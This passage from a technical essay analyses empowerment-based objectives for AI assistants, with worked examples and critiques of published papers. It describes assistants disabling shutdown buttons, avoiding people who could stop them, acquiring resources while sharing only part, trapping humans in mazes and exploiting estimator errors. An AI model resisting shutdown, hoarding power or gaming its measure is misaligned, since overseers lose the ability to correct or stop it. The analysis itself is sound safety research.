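Exact counting doesn't fix this failure, but a longer time window does. If the window is long enough, someone in the tunnel can walk out and reach every square in the room, so going in doesn't reduce the number of squares they can reach. Blocking the tunnel would then only remove three squares. The drawback is that with a long window, the robot ignores detours and delays.

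*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents effective empowerment as a way to help people reach the states they want rather than all possible states. This helps while the person is still on the way and the assistant doesn't know their destination. Once they sit down in the tunnel with a book, their actions become predictable and their effective empowerment falls to zero. It might be higher if they were outside looking for another way in.

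A longer window doesn't help with choices that are hard to undo, such as having a child. Whether a family's exact empowerment then rises or falls depends on what the state includes. If it includes where they could travel but not what they could do with their child, having the child counts as a loss, and an assistant would have a reason to discourage it. If the assistant instead maximizes joint empowerment, which adds the child's empowerment to the total, it may have a reason to encourage the family to have as many children as possible. Neither calculation accounts for whether the family wants a child.

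An assistant that values only a person's options would object to every large purchase. Defenders of empowerment can point out that options are useful for nearly any long-term goal, and savings, for example, do help with most plans. But people save in order to spend eventually.

### Adding a task reward

Du and colleagues addressed this by adding empowerment as a bonus to another reward, as they did with the lunar lander, where too large a bonus kept the craft in the air. In the tunnel, suppose the assistant earns $r$ for each step the person spends at their goal, plus $c$ for each bit of empowerment. It earns $r + 2c$ per step if the person is at the dead end and $4c$ if it keeps them outside, so it will let them stay inside only if $r > 2c$.

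The right weight therefore depends on the surroundings. If the room had several floors and the person outside could reach 256 squares within the window, their score would be 8 bits and the assistant would need $r > 6c$. The switchboard is worse because adding switches raises its score without limit, so for any fixed weight above zero, a large enough board outweighs the reward for opening the doors.

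A task reward also requires the designer to know the task. That is reasonable for landing a spacecraft between two flags, but much less so for a household robot. If the robot has to infer the task, it may again infer the wrong goal, although empowerment may limit the damage. For this reason, Du and colleagues hoped that future work would combine goal inference and empowerment, using each where the other is weak. A reward for the user's task also doesn't protect bystanders, because it has no term for them.

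### Scoring the goals themselves

Goal-attainment power handles several of these cases better. With the four rooms as the possible goals, it is 2 bits when the doors work, and the switchboard adds nothing. It also falls sharply when someone swaps the wires on the drinks machine, if the human model correctly predicts that customers will keep pressing the old buttons. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* accounts for bystanders by combining the power of everyone affected with an aversion to inequality, so the assistant can't easily make up for one person's heavy loss with another's gain.

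The improvement on the switchboard depends on the list of goals. If the designer also lists every pattern of switches as a goal, the person can reach 64 goals with the board on and five with the doors working, counting the current pattern. With no discounting, goal-attainment power is then 6 bits with the board on and 2.32 bits with the doors working. These values match empowerment over the final state, so the robot shuts the doors again. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an assistant maximizing this kind of measure can game the choice of goals, and say that none of their measures is a safe objective by itself.

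They propose using logs from deployed systems to check how much power people keep. The check needs two numbers: how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing, $\bar P$, and how many of the $N$ listed goals an average interaction satisfies, $\bar K$. Goal revelation is at least

$$\bar P\log_2\frac{\bar P}{\bar K/N} + (1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-\bar K/N}$$

For four goals, a success rate of 90% and an average of one satisfied goal per interaction, the formula gives 1.37 bits. Its value also rises when people do worse than chance. If an average interaction satisfies half of the goals, success rates of 10% and 90% both give 0.53 bits, so anyone using the check has to look at the success rate as well. The check also requires finding out what each person was trying to do. The researchers advise against training an assistant on this number, since that would corrupt it as a measurement.

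Goals that use up options remain a problem. If every square is a possible goal and the person's discount factor is 0.99, moving from the tunnel entrance to the dead end lowers goal-attainment power by at most 0.09 bits with the recommended exponent of 2, because the rest of the room is only three steps further away. That is far less than the drop in empowerment over a three-step window. But in a large enough room, the robot would still score slightly higher by keeping the person out, since the tunnel's three squares are a small share of the possible goals. Similarly, having a child puts some goals out of a family's reach for years, and the assistant counts that loss even if nobody in the family still has those goals.

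## Would a more capable assistant extend its own reach?

Even with exact computation, an assistant can have reasons to shut doors or discourage a family from having a child, but these failures don't make the assistant itself more powerful. A robot that can move blocks at the start of an experiment has the same ability at the end. Either the objective gives it no reason to extend its reach, or the experiments give it no opportunity. A more capable assistant would behave very differently in the two cases.

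### Two explanations

Someone who blames the lack of opportunity can argue as follows:

1. Today's assistants have small, fixed sets of actions, and their worlds contain no tools, money or knowledge to collect.
2. Their horizons are often short (about ten steps for ESR), so slow investments hardly count.
3. In a larger world, resources would let an assistant give people more influence than it otherwise could.
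4. The objective has no term for the assistant's reach, so holding resources costs nothing in itself.
5. An assistant that plans further ahead and searches better will therefore collect them.

Someone who credits the objective can reply:

1. The score measures how much outcomes depend on the person's actions.
2. When the assistant decides an outcome itself, that outcome depends less on the person, so the score falls.
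3. A more accurate estimator registers more of this loss, and a better planner foresees it.
4. A more capable assistant therefore has more reason to leave decisions to the person.

An assistant that takes over some of a person's decisions can greatly reduce their empowerment. Suppose a robot holds the only keys to 16 storerooms. If it always opens the room the person points at, the person has 4 bits of empowerment. If it picks a room at random, they have none. If it obeys half the time and picks at random the other half, they have 1.17 bits, a loss of 2.83 bits.

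But the objective doesn't penalize an obedient robot for holding all 16 keys, or for using the rooms for some other task at night, provided it puts everything back. It discourages the assistant from using power against the person's influence, but not from holding power on the person's behalf. It also doesn't protect bystanders unless their empowerment counts too.

The two arguments are therefore compatible, because an assistant could collect every key in the building and still open doors only on request. The formula gives no general reason for the assistant to hand over the keys, since a person who can open all 16 rooms unaided has 4 bits of empowerment, the same as a person with an obedient assistant. A short influence window favours leaving the keys with the assistant if it opens doors faster, but the person is better off holding them if the assistant might break down.

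### Twenty steps of acquisition

Whether collecting resources is worth the time depends on the discount factor. Suppose an assistant can start helping immediately and give a person 2 bits of influence at every step. Alternatively, it can spend 20 steps acquiring a resource, such as a workshop. The person then has 1 bit per step in the meantime and 4 bits per step afterwards. The discounted totals are

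$$V_{\text{help}}=\frac{2}{1-\gamma},\qquad V_{\text{acquire}}=\frac{1+3\gamma^{20}}{1-\gamma}$$

Acquiring the workshop gives the higher total if $\gamma^{20}>1/3$, which requires a discount factor above about 0.947. The numbers are invented, but *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* defines its objective as a discounted sum of this kind.

| Plan | Total at $\gamma$ = 0.9 | Total at $\gamma$ = 0.99 |
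|---|---|---|
| Help immediately | 20 bits | 200 bits |
| Acquire the workshop and share it | 13.6 bits | 345 bits |
| The same, with an estimator that reports at most 2 bits | 11.2 bits | 182 bits |
| Acquire the workshop and leave the person no influence | 8.8 bits | 18.2 bits |

If the estimator's output is capped at 2 bits, the assistant has no incentive to extend its reach at any discount factor, because the estimate leaves out the later benefit but still includes the 20 steps of reduced influence. Counting end states from four rollouts would impose this cap, and the batch size sets a similar cap for some contrastive estimators. An assistant trained with such an estimator would seem restrained until someone improved the estimator.

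ESR also has a cap that better estimation wouldn't remove. The cap comes from the definition of the objective and the person's controls, because a single choice among four actions can't convey more than 2 bits. The workshop could not give that person 4 bits per step unless it also gave them more actions to choose from.

The assistant never gains by acquiring a resource if doing so leaves the person no influence, whatever the discount factor, and a better estimator would not change this. But it can gain by acquiring a resource and sharing only part of it. At a discount factor of 0.99, acquiring the workshop is worthwhile if the person has more than 2.22 bits of influence afterwards. If the workshop let the assistant produce 64 different things, access to five of them would give the person 2.32 bits. The assistant would share the other 59 if doing so had no drawback. If sharing them took time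 or reduced the person's influence elsewhere, it could keep them to itself and still gain from acquiring the workshop.

### A tendency across many rewards

The expectation that capable agents will collect resources draws on research into instrumental convergence. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite one such paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021).

A small example shows why agents with very different goals might all seek power. An agent can take one prize on its left immediately, or spend a step going right and then choose the best of three. Each prize has a random value between 0 and 1. The best of three is worth 0.75 on average, so going right is the better choice with probability $0.75\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This probability is 7.5% when $\gamma = 0.1$ and 74% when $\gamma = 0.99$. Far-sighted agents therefore usually go where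 they have more options, even though the rewards don't specifically favour having them.

Human empowerment, however, is one particular reward, and a tendency that holds across many rewards may not hold for it. If all three prizes on the right left the person locked in a room, an assistant maximizing the person's empowerment would go left. As Heitzig and Potham point out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the robot's policy also changes its own effective reward, so a result that treats the reward as fixed would not automatically apply.

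Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, tested how horizons affect the value of being able to constrain someone else. Working at the company Gladstone AI, they simulated a human and an AI in a maze with 31 open squares. They trained the human on many randomly drawn rewards, froze the resulting policies, and then trained the AI against each of them with its own random rewards. The two sets of rewards were independent. For each state, they computed a quantity called POWER, which for the AI is

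$$\text{POWER}_A(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_A(s)-R_A(s)\right]$$

Here $V_A(s)$ is the total discounted reward the AI can expect from state $s$, and $R_A(s)$ is the part it receives in that state. POWER averages over the random rewards, so it measures how useful a state is to an agent that could have any goal.

With a discount factor of 0.1, the human's POWER at one junction was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when it stood at another junction, where it had more options. Across all states, the two agents' POWER values had a negative correlation, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other:

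| | $\gamma$ = 0.1 | $\gamma$ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a square | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents block each other | −0.45 | −0.45 |

When the agents could block each other and had long horizons, the AI's POWER was highest where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Harris and simonsdsuo report, without showing the data, that this advantage appeared fairly abruptly at a discount factor somewhere above 0.9.

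This is evidence that a longer horizon can make control over someone else valuable to an agent. It doesn't show that longer horizons increase conflict in general, since the average correlation was weaker at 0.99 when the agents could share a square and unchanged when they couldn't. High POWER also means only that trapping the human could be useful, and an agent with a particular reward might never do it. Unlike an assistant that maximizes the human's empowerment, the AI in this maze lost nothing when the human lost options.

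### Adding the robot's own empowerment

Some researchers have deliberately included the robot's own empowerment. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed an alternative to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself. They replaced the laws with three channel capacities:

- Human empowerment runs from the person's actions to the person's sensors, and corresponds to not harming people.
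- Transfer empowerment runs from the person's actions to the robot's sensors, and corresponds to obedience.
- Robot empowerment runs from the robot's actions to its own sensors, and corresponds to self-protection.

Transfer empowerment rises when the robot stays where the person can affect it and reacts predictably to what they do. It therefore rewards responsiveness, which the argument for restraint depends on. Robot empowerment can discourage responsiveness. In one simulation, a safety system switched the robot off whenever it came too close to a person, which let a person stop the robot by approaching it. The robot's empowerment dropped to zero at that distance, so a robot maximizing its own empowerment would keep away from people to avoid being stopped.

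Salge and Polani also describe a computer-controlled companion that Guckelsberger and colleagues built for a dungeon game. It maximized a weighted sum of several kinds of empowerment. In one scene it saved itself first, because the player had more health, and then removed two enemies. In another, the player could kill the companion with an arrow. The companion stayed out of the line of fire because its model treated all the player's actions as equally likely. It became less inclined to flee when the researchers changed the model to assume that the player would not kill it.

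A robot that maximizes a weighted sum of its own empowerment and the person's can have reason to take influence from the person. Suppose a plan raises the robot's empowerment from 3 bits to 6 and lowers the person's from 2 bits to 1. A robot that maximizes only the person's empowerment would reject the plan. A robot that gives its own empowerment more than a third of the weight of the person's would accept it, because its three-bit gain, once weighted, would exceed the person's one-bit loss.

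Salge and Polani present their scenarios as proofs of principle and treat the three measures as secondary to the robot's main task. The scenarios show that robot empowerment can produce self-protective behaviour in small simulations. They provide little evidence about assistants such as AvE and ESR, which have no term for robot empowerment.

### Buttons that stop the robot

An assistant can have a reason to protect itself even without a reward for its own empowerment, because it can't help anyone after it has stopped working. Heitzig and Potham examine a robot with two buttons, one that pauses and restarts it and one that destroys it. The person has $y$ bits of goal-attainment power while the robot is active and a smaller number, $x$, when it isn't. Each working button adds a bit, because the person might want to pause or destroy the robot. The robot can disable either button while active.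 At each step, it expects the person to pause it with probability $p$ and to destroy it with probability $q$.

Heitzig and Potham conclude that, for most values, the robot will disable the destroy button. It will leave the pause button working unless it expects to lose too much time for helping. In a simulation with $y=100$, $x=90$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the robot kept the pause button if $p$ was below about 1/11 and it had a non-negligible chance of being destroyed.

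The limit is much stricter under the paper's own definition of long-term power. By that definition, the robot's loss in each state is $2^{-\xi\eta I}$, where $I$ is the person's power and $\xi$ and $\eta$ control the aversion to inequality between people and over time. The printed proof uses $I^{-\xi\eta}$ instead. Following the definition with $\xi\eta=1$, the robot prefers a working pause button to having both buttons disabled only if

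$$\gamma p<\frac{1}{2^{\,y-x}-1}$$

The right-hand side is one third when the robot's help is worth 2 bits, and about one in a thousand when it is worth 10 bits, as in the simulation. If $\xi\eta$ is close to zero, the limit approaches $1/(y-x)$, which agrees with the paper's approximation. The direction of the result is the same under the corrected calculation, but a very helpful robot is far less willing to let people pause it.

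A longer planning horizon also strengthens self-protection. Suppose the person never pauses the robot, its help is worth 2 bits, and $\xi\eta$ is again 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot leaves the destroy button working if it expects less than a 0.8% chance per step that the person will press it. With a discount factor of 0.99, that chance must be below 0.07%. The robot knows the probabilities and computes the objective exactly, so a poor estimator doesn't explain its resistance.

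### Power gained by accident and options given up

Heitzig and Potham also predict, without formal analysis, that a robot might gain more power than the people it helps. For example, a robot doing research could share all its findings, but people might understand only some of them. Everyone would gain power, but the robot would gain the most. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem if human power also grows.

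Another of their predictions would narrow the robot's reach. A robot that can commit to a course of action has a reason to do so, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond. The proof assumes a fully rational person who believes the commitment. In that case, the robot does best by committing to the policy it would have chosen anyway, so it becomes more predictable and loses only options it had no reason to use.

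Extending the paper's precaution against breakdowns provides a stronger restraint. The designer makes the robot assume that at each step it has a small chance of becoming permanently corrupted, after which it would work to reduce human power. This would give the robot a reason to limit its reach, since a corrupted robot with more resources could do more damage.

In the workshop example, suppose a corrupted robot leaves the person with 1 bit if it never sought the workshop, and with nothing if it has acquired the workshop or is acquiring it. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of corruption per step, acquiring the workshop totals 151 bits and helping immediately totals 150, so the advantage of acquiring it almost disappears. With a 2% chance, helping immediately totals 134 bits and acquiring the workshop only 89. Unlike the ordinary objective, this version penalizes the robot for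 holding dangerous abilities even while it is behaving well.

### Cannell's case for empowerment

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) argues that an AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values, because nearly all long-term goals benefit from more knowledge, health, wealth and influence. The AI can instead empower people and let them pursue whatever they want.

Cannell accepts that such an AI would seek its own empowerment at first, and thinks it would probably do best to start by improving itself. Its plans would look much like those of a selfish AI and diverge only later, at a time that depends on its discount rate or planning horizon. The two would be hard to tell apart by their words or actions, so he suggests inspecting their internal workings and testing them in isolated simulations.

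The workshop example has the same difficulty. During the first 20 steps, the person has 1 bit per step whether the assistant plans to share the workshop or keep it, so an observer who sees only those steps can't tell which plan it has. Good behaviour in a short trial is therefore weak evidence of what the assistant will do once it has the resource.

One commenter on the post doubts that an AI would learn a usable concept of empowerment by default. The commenter understands the word but has no idea how to spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. It is also unclear which training signal would reliably produce the right motivation. For example, a person who feels bad about someone else's helplessness may help them or avoid thinking about them.

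The commenter and another critic, Charlie Steiner, also object that an empowering AI would have people accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell agrees that a long horizon favours saving. He suggests matching the AI's discount rate to the person's, or using learned human values for short-term choices and empowerment for long-term ones. The second suggestion requires some of the goal inference that empowerment was supposed to replace.

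The commenter then compares two ways an AI could make someone richer. It could spend Monday collecting resources and hand them over on Tuesday, or it could spend Monday brainwashing the person to pursue wealth more effectively. Cannell replies that an AI more capable than people would do better to produce the wealth itself. If he is right, the assistant would have less reason to manipulate people, but only because productive power would be concentrated in the assistant. His argument also assumes that manipulation remains less efficient than producing the wealth directly.

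Cannell thinks being correctable matters only if the AI starts with the wrong objective. But an approximate objective could easily be wrong. If the robot with two buttons overestimates its own usefulness, for example, it has too much reason to disable the button that would let someone fix the mistake.

### Better estimates, longer horizons and stronger search

Designers can make an assistant "more capable" in several ways, and the differences between them can matter. One way is to improve its estimates, which brings the score closer to the intended quantity. The comparisons of ESR with AvE don't test whether better estimates make assistants seek resources, because the assistants in them had no means of extending their abilities.

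In principle, a better estimate of empowerment could either restrain an assistant or encourage it to seek power. It would penalize a copilot for overriding the player, which AvE's variance bonus did not do. It would also reveal the benefit of the workshop to an assistant whose old estimator could not return more than 2 bits.

Exact capacity can even remove a good reason to help. Cannell points out that some sequence of keystrokes would give any of us control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Nobody could work out that sequence, but exact capacity counts every sequence a person could type. By that standard the person already has access to the money, so an assistant would gain little by helping them earn some. A human model that excludes sequences nobody could work out would give the assistant a more sensible incentive.

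A longer planning horizon makes investments worthwhile, including investments in the assistant itself, but it can also prevent harm. Cannell recounts that in Franzmeyer and colleagues' grid world, the assistant that blocked a leader's way into a dead end moved aside when its horizon was long enough. In the maze experiments, however, blocking someone gained new value at long horizons, so the effect depends on the reward and the surroundings. In ESR, a higher discount factor also changes how the program measures influence, which can lead it to reward a jammed switch.

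An assistant that gets better at finding high-scoring plans can produce worse results if its estimator stays the same. Suppose 999 plans in 1,000 give the person 2 bits of influence and the estimator scores them correctly, while the remaining plan gives the person no influence but is mistakenly scored at 3 bits. An assistant that compares ten randomly chosen plans will pick a faulty one about 1% of the time. If it compares 1,000, it will do so about 63% of the time, and the person's average influence will fall from 1.98 bits to 0.74. With 10,000 plans, it will almost always choose a faulty one.

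Heitzig and Potham give this kind of error as a reason to limit how hard the robot maximizes. Some actions may only seem to empower people, because the robot's model is wrong or the measure leaves out something important. Their robot picks action $a$ with a probability proportional to $2^{\beta_r Q(a)}$, where $Q(a)$ is the action's score and a higher $\beta_r$ means harder maximization. Suppose one of 1,000 plans is faulty and scores 1 point higher than the others, which all score the same. The robot would pick the faulty plan 0.2% of the time with $\beta_r=1$, 3% with $\beta_r=5$ and 51% with $\beta_r=10$.

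Limiting the search makes the robot safer but gives up some useful help, because it makes real improvements less likely to be chosen along with errors. If the estimator were right that the unusual plan gave the person 3 bits, a robot with $\beta_r=1$ would still choose it only 0.2% of the time. Heitzig and Potham argue for soft maximization but don't report an experiment that measures the best setting.

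Cannell is less worried about approximation, arguing that developers are unlikely to use approximations that break the link between empowerment and other goals, and that such errors would hamper a selfish AI just as much. But an assistant that acts on a bad estimate can harm the person it serves, whereas a selfish agent mainly harms its own prospects. Developers may also find an estimator accurate on ordinary plans and miss the rare errors that a stronger search would find. An assistant with more reach can add to those errors by tampering with what the estimator observes, for instance by turning a camera away.

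### Testing an assistant that can acquire abilities

The experiments with AvE and ESR gave the assistant a fixed set of actions. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* compared assistants whose different abilities were set in advance. None of these assistants had to choose between helping immediately and becoming more capable first.

A small grid would be enough to test this directly. Researchers could place a trolley that lets the robot shift several blocks at once about 20 moves away, so that fetching it delays help to a trapped person. They could then train robots with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, using both exact empowerment and an estimator with a low cap. If opportunity and horizon explain the modest behaviour of today's assistants, robots trained with exact empowerment and a discount factor of 0.99 should fetch the trolley when its later benefits outweigh the delay, and those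 trained with the capped estimator should leave it.

In another version, fetching the trolley would permanently lock the person in. A robot restrained by the objective should then leave the trolley alone at every discount factor, as long as its estimator accounts for the lock. The researchers could also keep an imperfect estimator fixed while giving the robot more time to search for plans. The grid is small enough for them to compute the person's exact empowerment after each plan. If the estimated score kept rising while exact empowerment fell, the robot would be exploiting the estimator's errors.
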